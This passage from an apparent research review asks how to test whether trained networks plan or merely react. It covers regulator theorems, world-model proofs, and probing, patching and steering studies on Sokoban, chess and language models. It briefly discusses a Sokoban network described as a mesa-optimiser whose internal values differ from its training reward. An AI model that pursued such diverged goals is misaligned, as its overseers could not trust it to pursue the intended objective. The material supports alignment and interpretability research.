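Wentworth's result requires four conditions: the regulator decides optimally, its information arrives in at least two parts, storing information is penalized enough that it keeps nothing superfluous, and the later information can select among many different tasks. The stored information is then equivalent to the probability of each state of the world, given what the regulator has observed. Trained networks meet these conditions only roughly, since they are rarely optimal and ordinary training doesn't penalize memory use. The result also concerns beliefs about the state of the world, which a network could have without any separate knowledge of what the valve does.

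In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop such conditions and prove a result for every successful regulator. An observer assigns each internal state of the regulator a set of possible environment states, and treats that set as the regulator's belief. The assignment is valid if the beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would after each action and sensor reading. Every good regulator allows at least one valid assignment, but so does a doorstop, whose single belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and contrast the doorstop with a detective whose beliefs narrow with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses the interpretation, so a tester can't use the theorem to find out what the regulator itself contains.

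### Cancelling a disturbance that repeats

Control theorists have a related result, the internal model principle, which Virgo and colleagues trace to a 1976 paper by Francis and Wonham. The principle is usually stated as a requirement that a feedback regulator contain a dynamic model of its environment. *The Internal Model Principle*, an online explanation, warns that every word of that statement needs qualification, but a leaking tank illustrates the main idea.

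Suppose the tank loses 1 unit at every step. The reactive controller adds nothing at 20, so the level falls to 19. From then on, the controller adds 1 unit at each step and the tank loses 1, so the level stays at 19. To hold the level at 20, a controller has to keep adding 1 unit per step while its reading shows no error. It therefore has to store the size of the leak, for example by adding up its past errors. If the leak alternates between 1 and 2 units, the controller has to alternate between adding 1 and 2 units. Its reading is 20 every time, so it has to generate the alternation internally.

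Thobani sets out Wonham's 2018 general version of the principle, which makes four assumptions. The first is that the disturbance determines the states of the controller and the thing it controls. The second is that regulation eventually becomes perfect. The third is that, while there is no error, the controller runs on its own, with each state fixing the next. The fourth is that the controller's states during perfect regulation are enough to work out the state the disturbance started in. It follows that different states of the disturbance correspond to different states of the controller.

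A commenter on the online explanation objected that this assumes the conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, but replied that the assumptions are supposed to hold naturally for real controllers that do their job. Thobani objects that the definition of a model is still too loose. The spring in a bicycle's suspension has a different length for each height of the ground, so it mirrors the terrain, but it doesn't predict anything. Thobani thinks a model has to make predictions that the agent can use. Sepulchre and co-authors also point out that, for continuous signals, the principle requires an exact internal generator, which would need unrealistically precise calibration.

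Even where the principle holds, it requires only a model of the disturbance. The controller for the alternating leak needs a two-beat clock and the right amount for each beat, which makes it a scheduled anticipator. If someone reversed the valve, the clock would keep sending +1 and +2 until errors appeared.

### Reading transition probabilities from choices

More recent theorems require success on many tasks instead of perfect success on one. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) study an agent that learns what has changed in its environment and must decide well without further training, much as in a change test. They prove that an agent that does this for a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, and that the better its decisions, the more accurate the model. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients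 have had a certain treatment. To assess these patients well without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and symptoms. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a diagnosis. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to actions that do, such as opening a valve, but they don't prove it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers actions that change the world. It assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, where the agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. "Reach 24 units, then 18,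 then 20" has a depth of 3. An agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 succeeds at least 60% of the time.

The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose the tank's valve sometimes sticks, so that a command of +2 at level 20 raises the level with an unknown probability P. The agent will make ten attempts, returning to 20 after each one. It meets the goal if it begins by draining water and at most k attempts succeed, or if it begins by doing nothing and more than k succeed. The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so a capable agent has to begin with the action paired with the more likely result.

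If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. An ideal agent therefore begins by doing nothing for every k up to 6, and by draining from k = 7 onwards. This switch at 7 estimates P as 7/10. A less reliable agent with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely result only if it is at least half as likely as the other, so the agent must switch at 6, 7 or 8.

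Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one for giving the command at the right level and one for its result, and the opening action adds one more. Ten attempts therefore make a goal of depth 21. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the largest possible error is:

| Goal depth n | Attempts | Failure rate δ | Largest error |
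|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 5 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0 | 0.01 |

An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate therefore reveals as much as a perfect one if its goals are about twice as deep. Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many attempts. The method can also miss rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so a capable agent may never have learned that the valve occasionally jams.

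The bound is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible. In the ordinary tank, where every command works, one attempt is enough to check what a command does at a given level, because an agent with any δ below 1 never chooses an impossible result over a possible one. This partly answers the sceptic. A table containing the right opening action for all of these goals would contain a world model, because an observer could work out from it what every valve setting does at every level.

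Richens and colleagues also prove that the result requires looking ahead. If an agent is optimal only at goals it must reach with its next action, we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from its policy. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely it is to work. Its policy would also be optimal in a world where all actions had the same effect, since every choice would be equally good. The reactive controller in the tank is close to this case. It picks the command that brings the next reading closest to 20, and the same commands would be just as good if the valve were disconnected.

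The experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Ten agents were trained on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and the method then estimated the transition probabilities from their choices. At goal depth 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents to 0.066 for the most experienced. At depth 50, it fell from 0.157 to 0.034. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the most experienced agents only slightly further, to 0.031. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them, but the method still worked well on average.

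These agents, however, had a world model by design. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates, which the researchers recovered without looking inside the agents. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find a world model when an agent has one, but not that other kinds of training would produce one.

### Random choices and hidden states

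The 2025 proof assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation and sees the full state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, its proof requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two ways of meeting an either-or goal already has at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing can be learned about its world model from those choices.

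Cifuentes also shows that far fewer goals are enough. The ten-attempt goal above allows successes and failures in any order, which makes 1,024 sequences. A simpler goal allows only two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. With P = 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 for a single failure, but four in a row have a probability of only 0.240. An ideal agent therefore prefers three successes to one failure, and one failure to four successes. These two choices show that P is between about 0.68 and 0.72. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to log n/n, faster than in the original bound. The simplified method in the 2025 experiment also used goals of this kind.

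The extension to hidden states shows less about what a network knows than it seems to. It covers even a network whose gauge is stuck and gives the same reading at every level, but the goals still refer to the true level. Cifuentes notes that after the opening action, the best policy in the proof moves at random until it has made all its attempts. The network can therefore reach its goal without finding out that it has. If the goals referred to the gauge reading instead, a network with a stuck gauge could be optimal without knowing anything about the valve, and an observer could recover nothing. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slowness is penalized, as it always is in regulation.

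### A recoverable model may go unused

Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A railway clerk who has memorised the quickest route between every two stations may never have seen a map, but a visitor who asked for enough routes could work out which stations are neighbours and draw one. When a line closes, the clerk keeps giving the old routes. Similarly, an observer can extract facts about the tank from a table of valve settings, but the system doesn't use those facts to choose an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, observes that the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. That use of the term is too broad for a test of goal pursuit.

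Success on combinations held back from training, as in the change tests, also makes it implausible that the network is using a lookup table. Ten facts with ten possible values each make ten billion tasks, so a network that does well on a random sample of unseen ones is unlikely to have stored a separate answer for each. This argument relies on sampling rather than on the theorems, and it counts only against a lookup table.

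A network can do just as well by applying a formula, without planning. In the tank, the best response to any draw d between 2 and 6 units is to add (d − 2)/2 at step 3, open the valve fully at step 4, and then use ordinary feedback. If the valve is reversed, the network only has to change the sign of every command. This rule also works for draws that never occurred in training, such as 3.7 units. It passes the combined test with a reversed valve and a draw of 2, where it sends a single −2 at step 4, as the planner does. Deriving the formula by algebra requires a model of the tank, but a network that has acquired it through training can apply it without predicting or comparing anything. Distinguishing such a network from a planner requires evidence from inside the network.

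The theorems also require success at many goals, whereas a regulator usually has one. Richens and colleagues build their goals from conditions that must hold now, next or eventually. They leave out conditions that must always hold, which is the natural way to describe keeping a level at 20. A seven-step run could count as a sequence of seven sub-goals, but the sequence would still be a single goal. The tank's squared penalty also allows degrees of success, which their goals don't. Training the tank network to accept either-or goals would solve this, but the experimenter would then be testing a different network.

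Language models are easier to test this way because a prompt can state a new goal. Suppose an agent that runs a storeroom has records of past deliveries. The experimenter could tell it to order cans first if it expects at most k of the next ten deliveries to be late, and bottles first if it expects more. Repeating this with different values of k would show what probability of lateness the agent's choices imply. But the agent might calculate that probability correctly when someone asks and still ignore late deliveries when it restocks for the street fair.

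### Using the world as its own model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model. On this view, a robot doesn't need an internal map, because it can sense its surroundings again whenever it needs information. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as evidence that general agents can't be built without learning a world model. The two positions conflict less than this suggests. Brooks was arguing against explicit representations, and a capable robot could have none and still be consistent with the theorem, as long as someone could work out the facts about its world from its behaviour.

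Brooks's approach works for tasks where the necessary information is available in time. In the tank, the gauge shows the draw too late, but the cue light is also part of the world, and a reflex can respond to it.

A network could even handle the reversed valve this way. At step 1 it sends a trial command of +1, and the level falls to 19. At step 2 it detects the fall, reverses the sign of its commands and returns the tank to 20. It then prepares for the draw as usual. Its total penalty is 9, only 1 more than for a planner that relied on the announcement, so the score barely separates the two. The trial command separates them more clearly, although a planner that treated the announcement as uncertain might send one too. The experimenter can prevent such trials by locking the valve until step 3, so that the network's first command is already part of its preparation.

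## Looking inside the network for forecasts that guide action

A network that applies a formula can send the tank the same commands as a planner without predicting the level each valve setting would produce. Researchers can look for this difference in the network's intermediate results. At each step, the network turns its inputs into a long list of numbers, called its activity, and turns those numbers into an action. Researchers can record the activity, read information from it, and alter it while the network runs.

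### Four signatures

Four findings would be evidence of planning, in rising order of strength:

1. *A disturbance forecast*: the activity reveals the coming draw before step 4.
2. *Consequence forecasts*: the activity reveals what the level would be under each valve setting, including settings the network does not choose.
3. *Forecasts that guide action*: altering a forecast changes the valve setting in the direction that a planner's calculation predicts.
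4. *A separate aim*: the network stores its set-point apart from its forecasts, so an experimenter can alter the set-point alone, and the network then makes a different choice from the same forecasts.

| Signature | Reactive controller | Scheduled anticipator | Cue-driven anticipator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance forecast | Only if it carries the light's signal along unused | Yes, in its clock | Yes, in its memory of the light | Yes |
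| Consequence forecasts | No | No | No | Yes |
| Forecasts that guide action | No | Only the forecast of when a draw is due | Only the forecast that a draw is due | Yes, including consequence forecasts |
| Separate aim | A stored set-point, but no forecasts | At most a set-point for its feedback | At most a set-point for its feedback | Yes |

A cue-driven anticipator stops filling the tank when its memory of the light is erased, so an experimenter who edits only the disturbance forecast could mistake it for a planner. An editable set-point can mislead in the same way, since a thermostat has one and is not a planner. A separate aim is strong evidence only in a network whose forecasts of its actions' consequences also guide what it does.

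The most informative edit changes the forecast for a single valve setting. Suppose the valve moves in whole units, and at the start of step 3 the experimenter alters the forecast for +2 so that the level stays at 20 instead of rising to 22. A planner would now calculate a total cost of 20 for +2 and 11 for +1, so it should switch to +1. A network that uses the formula has no forecast for a single setting, so the experimenter would find nothing to alter.

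To test for a separate aim, the experimenter could lower the stored set-point from 20 to 18 at the same moment. The planner should then leave the valve shut at step 3, because the tank already holds the 2 extra units needed before a draw of 6. A reactive controller with the same edit would drain 2 units.

### Reading a forecast with a decoder

A decoder is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from a network's activity. The literature also calls it a probe. To look for a disturbance forecast, an experimenter could run the tank network a thousand times, with the light and the draw in half the runs and neither in the rest. If the light goes out after step 1, the inputs at step 2 are the same in every run. The experimenter saves the activity h₁, h₂, … at step 2 and trains a linear decoder on 800 of the runs. It computes

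score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

and predicts a draw if the score is above zero. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. The other 200 runs then show how often the decoder is right about runs it has not seen. A decoder that saw only the inputs at step 2 would be right half the time, so any higher accuracy comes from information that the network has kept.

That information may be a memory of the light rather than a forecast of the draw, because the two always occur together in these runs. If the developers trained the network with a white light and a blue light that both precede a draw, the experimenter can train the decoder on white-light runs and test it on blue-light runs. If the decoder still works, it has found something common to both lights, which could be the draw or the network's own upcoming response. Decoders should also be small, since a large one may compute the answer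 itself rather than reading it from the network.

Forecasts of an action's consequences need different training data. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) explains that a model used for planning has to predict what happens to y if someone intervenes to set x, written P(y | do(x)). A record of past behaviour gives only P(y | x), how y varied with x. The two are equal if the agent takes the full state into account, no hidden variable affects both the action and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions and states.

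Ordinary runs of the tank don't show what would have happened under the valve setting the network didn't choose. In the best run, the network opens the valve at steps 3, 4 and 5, and the level changes by +2, −4 and +2, which add up to zero. The level also doesn't change when the valve is shut, so opening the valve seems to make no difference on average. To get the missing data, the experimenter should copy the simulated tank at a given moment, try each setting in a separate copy, and train one decoder per setting on the resulting levels.

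A decoder could succeed even on a network that doesn't forecast the consequences of its actions. The next level is the present level plus the valve setting minus the draw, so a linear decoder that finds the level and the draw in the network's activity can calculate the next level itself. An irregular valve, such as one that jams at certain levels, would make this harder. But only editing the activity can show whether the network uses the information the decoder reads.

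### Altering the activity

Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. In the tank, it takes four steps:

1. Run the network with the light and save its activity at step 2.
2. Run it again without the light and pause at step 2.
3. Replace part of the activity with the saved numbers.
4. Let the run continue and see whether the valve opens at step 3.

If the valve opens, the replaced numbers carry something that the network uses to prepare. To rule out a general disruption, the experimenter repeats the procedure with numbers from an unrelated run. The result is informative only if replacing a small, identified part of the activity is enough to open the valve, because replacing all of the activity in a recurrent network makes the second run continue exactly like the first, whatever the mechanism.

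Steering is a related method that adds a vector to the activity instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is often the average activity in one kind of run minus the average in another, and α sets the strength of the push.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues applied both decoding and patching to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model read a whole grid as text, reasoned in words, and chose one move at a time towards a goal square. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change the model's performance, but larger grids and more walls lowered it.

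The researchers trained a decoder to report whether a square held a wall, the agent, the goal or nothing, given the model's activity and the square's coordinates. A non-linear decoder was right about 70% of the time. On its best grid size, it was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear decoder. The decoded maps were blurred. They usually marked several squares around the true goal and often missed walls.

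Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the decoders that the model stores its map non-linearly, but the gap is weak evidence for this. A linear decoder could hardly place the goal in different squares for different grids, even if the model stored the goal's position linearly, because the decoder adds a contribution from the activity to one from the coordinates and can't make either depend on the other.

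Accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while accuracy in decoding the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Longer plans were much harder to decode. At best, a decoder recovered the next five moves in 7.3% of cases, using activity from before the reasoning. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but that is an easy standard to beat because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction. The decoder predicted all the moves at once, so it could not use earlier decoded moves to guess later ones.

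The decoded maps partly explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. But depending on grid size, 61% to 87% of the moves that looked wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid, so many of the map's errors must come from the decoder rather than the model.

The model picked up the useless key mentioned earlier in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often in these grids than in matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Any account of the model's goals would have to explain why it moves towards useless keys.

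For the patching experiment, the researchers made pairs of 7-by-7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved far enough to change which moves were best. They then copied activity from one grid to the other at a single layer (one stage of the network's processing). The chosen move did not change in any of 456 runs. Copying at all layers at once always changed the move, but this replaces nearly everything. Doing so at the part of the text that describes the grid amounts to showing the model the other grid.

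A negative result from one layer doesn't prove that the model doesn't use its map, since other layers may supply the same information. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar case in mice. Before a mouse moves, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern did not recover before the mouse had to move. Testing a network may likewise require editing it in several places at once, with the edits limited to the map.

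This study finds at most something related to the weakest of the four signatures. Nothing in the grid disturbs the agent, so there is no disturbance to forecast. The map describes the present, which the model has just read, and the decoded plan lists the model's own upcoming moves. Neither shows what would happen if the model made a move it rejects. Patching did not show that a specific part of the model's activity guides its choice, even when the researchers moved the goal.

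### Plans inside game-playing networks

Smaller networks trained on a single game provide better evidence that forecasts guide action. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned Sokoban from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

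Researchers trained linear decoders on the network's activations to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Decoders trained directly on the board did far worse, so the network itself had computed much of this information.

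The decoded plan also became more accurate when the agent had to wait for five steps at the start of a puzzle, although nothing on the board had changed. In some examples, the plan began as a direct route that would not work and then changed to a longer one. The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the same point in training that decodable plans appeared.

To test whether the plans guided the agent, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which the agent had a short and a long route, and 200 in which a box did. They used the decoders' weights as steering vectors, adding the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. The agent had to find the rest of the long route itself. Depending on the layer, it took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, and it pushed the box along the long route in 56% to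 81%. Vectors of similar size from untrained decoders succeeded in about 30% of cases for the agent and 4% to 32% for the box.

These results come close to showing forecasts that guide action, because the box decoder reads a predicted effect on the world, and editing that prediction changes what the agent does. But the edit may have changed an intention instead of a forecast, since marking a square as "never" could act as an instruction to stay off it rather than a prediction that going there would end badly. A stronger test would be to make the network represent a passage as blocked and see whether the agent finds another route.

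Later work examines how the same type of network builds its plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead. It also found that the agent sometimes paces in circles at the start of a puzzle, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) then located the plan without decoders. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board, and 59 of them store routes. High activity on a square in a "right" channel, for example, means a box or the agent will move right from there. Clearing the stored values in these 59 channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

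The network extends a route through the weights that connect its channels. These weights pass activity from a square to the one that a move would lead to, so they encode part of what each move does. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits a wall, negative activity travels back along it and erases it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled the network to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This result would be hard to explain if the network relied on a stored table of responses.

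This is the best evidence so far that a network trained only on rewards can compute the results of possible moves and use them to choose a move. It is also a reason to trust decoders less. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move by editing its planned path, they succeeded in 53.2% of cases through the channels but in only 20.7% through the decoders from earlier work. Those decoders had given weight to channels that merely varied along with the plan.

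It is less clear whether the network has a separate aim. It stores the targets' locations in separate channels, so an experimenter could change a stored location and see whether the agent pushes a box to the new place. However, a target's location is a fact about the board. The aim of getting boxes onto targets is built into the weights, and no single number represents it.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is nevertheless a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They add that its internal values differ from the reward it was trained on. The reward subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the activity along a route does not reflect the route's length. The network usually picks short routes because the two ends of a short route meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

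Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program built to win games rather than for research. They studied how its network chose moves without its usual search. In positions with a single best line of play, a decoder predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Patching showed that the squares involved in these later moves had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. Jenner and colleagues selected difficult puzzles that simple rules of thumb would get wrong, so the result does not apply to every position.

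Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several alternative lines, although this varies greatly with the position. The alternative lines matter because a forecast of consequences has to cover actions the network does not take. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that, in puzzles the network gets wrong, what it has learned about typical good moves can override its look-ahead. A network could therefore fail a change test even though it forecasts correctly.

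### Planned words in language models

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Preparing helps when they write rhyming lines, because the second line must end in a rhyme with the first and the words before it must lead there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and published the work in the company's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They split the model's activity into features, components that each tend to respond to one concept.

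Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a first line about a carrot that ended in "grab it", and the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it. When they added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" to 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

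This case does not show an aim separate from the forecast, although the model may seem to be choosing between two candidate words that both satisfy the rhyme. The word "rabbit" is both the ending the model predicts and the ending it works towards. If the forecast and the aim are the same feature, an experimenter can't change one without also changing the other.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes a stricter definition of planning in language models. The model must have an internal representation that causes it both to produce a later word and to choose earlier words that prepare for it. Decoding a future word is not enough, because a decoder could also predict many future outputs of a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and that program needs no plan.

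Researchers tested five sizes of the open model Qwen-3 on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it names the job. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose "an" correctly, and when it did, features for "accountant" were already active. Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five often corrected mistakes, even in smaller models, but boosting random features did not help. Neither edit had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models choose by default.

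Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. Steering the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme produced that rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the new second lines did not lead up to it any better than the original lines did. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models rarely plan several words ahead.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more generous conclusion, calling implicit planning universal in the models they studied. To check the words before the rhyme, they deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second line, then asked the model to supply the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones, so the earlier words in that line must have prepared for the rhyme.

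The two studies differ partly in where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, two of Google's open models. Steering at the last word changes the model's record of what it has to rhyme with. In the tank, the equivalent would be editing the network's memory of the light, so that it remembers one that signals a draw of 6 units instead of 4. A cue-driven anticipator would also prepare differently after that edit, so steering at the last word shows anticipation but doesn't show that the model has formed a plan.

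Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two places. They trained decoders to predict the rhyming word from the activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the word appeared. This worked well in the largest models of three families, but in ordinary text, a decoder predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than predictions based only on word frequency. Ma and Rui then patched in activity from a line with a different last word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

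| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

All three models had readable information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma used it. The others retrieved the information from the rhyme word each time it was needed. In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Their patching experiment used only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between Gemma and the other models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

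### Preparation without an evident aim

Even information that a network computes early and uses later is not necessarily part of a plan. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), by Wu, Morris and Levine, gives two explanations for why future tokens can be read from a model's activity. In the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something that does not help with the present token because it will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to be useful later.

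To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu, Morris and Levine trained models "myopically", so that success on later tokens could not shape the computation at earlier ones. If pre-caching were important, myopic models should do much worse than ordinary ones. In small models the size of GPT-2, the results mostly supported the breadcrumbs explanation, but pre-caching became more important in larger models.

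A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), examined Google's Gemma 2 and found that features training had shaped for later use were less helpful in predicting future tokens than features that served the present token. If pre-caching explained why future tokens are readable, the features shaped for later use should have been the most helpful, so the result again favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

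The tank's cue rule is a simple case of pre-caching. The network's memory of the light has no use at steps 1 and 2, but the network keeps it because training rewarded what the memory made possible at step 3. Pre-caching can therefore happen without any forecast of what the valve does.

How far ahead a model computes also depends on what the task rewards. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar computed information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about much later tokens. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) studies coming events in stories. It examines whether an event can be read from the model's activity and, as a separate question, whether steering can change the story.

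The language-model result most like regulation concerns line breaking. In fixed-width text, a writer must prevent the error by starting a new line before a word runs past the margin. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line together activate features for the distance to the limit. These combine with features for the word the model plans to write next and lead it to start a new line.

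This resembles forecasting a consequence, since whether the line would run over depends on the length of a word the model has not yet written. The margin is also separate from the word, so researchers could test for a separate aim by changing only the stored width and checking where the line breaks. However, a learned rule that compares two lengths could produce the same breaks without forecasting the result of each option.

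Anthropic's researchers first tried decoding and patching on this task and made little progress. In hindsight, they had trained decoders for quantities the model did not store cleanly, such as a combination of position and line width. The same could happen with the tank if an experimenter looked for the level and the set-point when the network stored only the difference between them. A planner built that way could forecast that difference for every valve setting and choose well, but it would have no stored set-point for the experimenter to alter.

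## Whether existing measures of goal-directedness register the difference

Altering tasks and editing a network's activity takes a lot of work. A tester could skip most of it if a published measure already separated planners from learned reflexes. Researchers have proposed several measures of goal-directedness since 2018, and most compute a number from a record of behaviour. The tank is small enough to calculate how the reactive controller, the cue rule and the planner would score.

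### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may attribute goals and beliefs to a system whenever this helps us predict what it will do, a strategy he called the intentional stance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

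Since a system may pursue a goal clumsily, the first prediction comes from a whole family of policies. For each level of success at the goal, the family contains the most random policy that achieves it. A number β, which stands for skill, picks out one member. At β = 0 the policy acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score is

MEG = max over β of E[ Σₜ ( ln p_β(aₜ | sₜ) − ln(1/k) ) ]

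where aₜ is the system's action in situation sₜ, p_β is the probability that the policy with skill β would take that action, and k is the number of available actions. E stands for the average over the system's own runs, and the tester uses whichever β gives the highest result.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting policy does so with probability 0.8. The log-probability this policy assigns to the mouse's move averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

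The same calculation works with warmth in place of the cheese. A room is equally likely to be too cold or warm enough. A thermostat that always switches the heating on in the first case and leaves it off in the second also scores 0.69. The formula has no term for how a system arrives at its choice, so a reflex and a plan that produce the same choices get the same score.

In the tank, with valve settings in whole units, a system makes seven choices among five options, so the maximum score is 7 ln 5, or about 11.3. A system reaches it by always taking the one best action. The planner and the cue rule both do this in ordinary runs, so each scores 11.3. The reactive controller scores about 0.84. Its penalty of 56 is well below the average of 200 for random valve settings, but a fair share of random sequences do about as well, so assuming it has the goal barely helps to predict its actions.

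The gap between 0.84 and 11.3 reflects only how closely each system matches the best possible policy, not whether it anticipates. If the tank started at 17 units and no draw followed, the best policy would be to correct the error at once, and the reactive controller would also score 11.3.

The score also depends on which goal the tester assumes. For unknown goals, MacDermott and colleagues offer a second version that searches a set of possible goals for the one that best predicts the behaviour. They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid where an agent must reach a goal while wind pushes it towards a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to a three-square strip, the score for the official goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 because more policies now did well. The score from the search stayed near 34 because the agent still headed for the nearest squares, and a narrower goal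 described that behaviour well.

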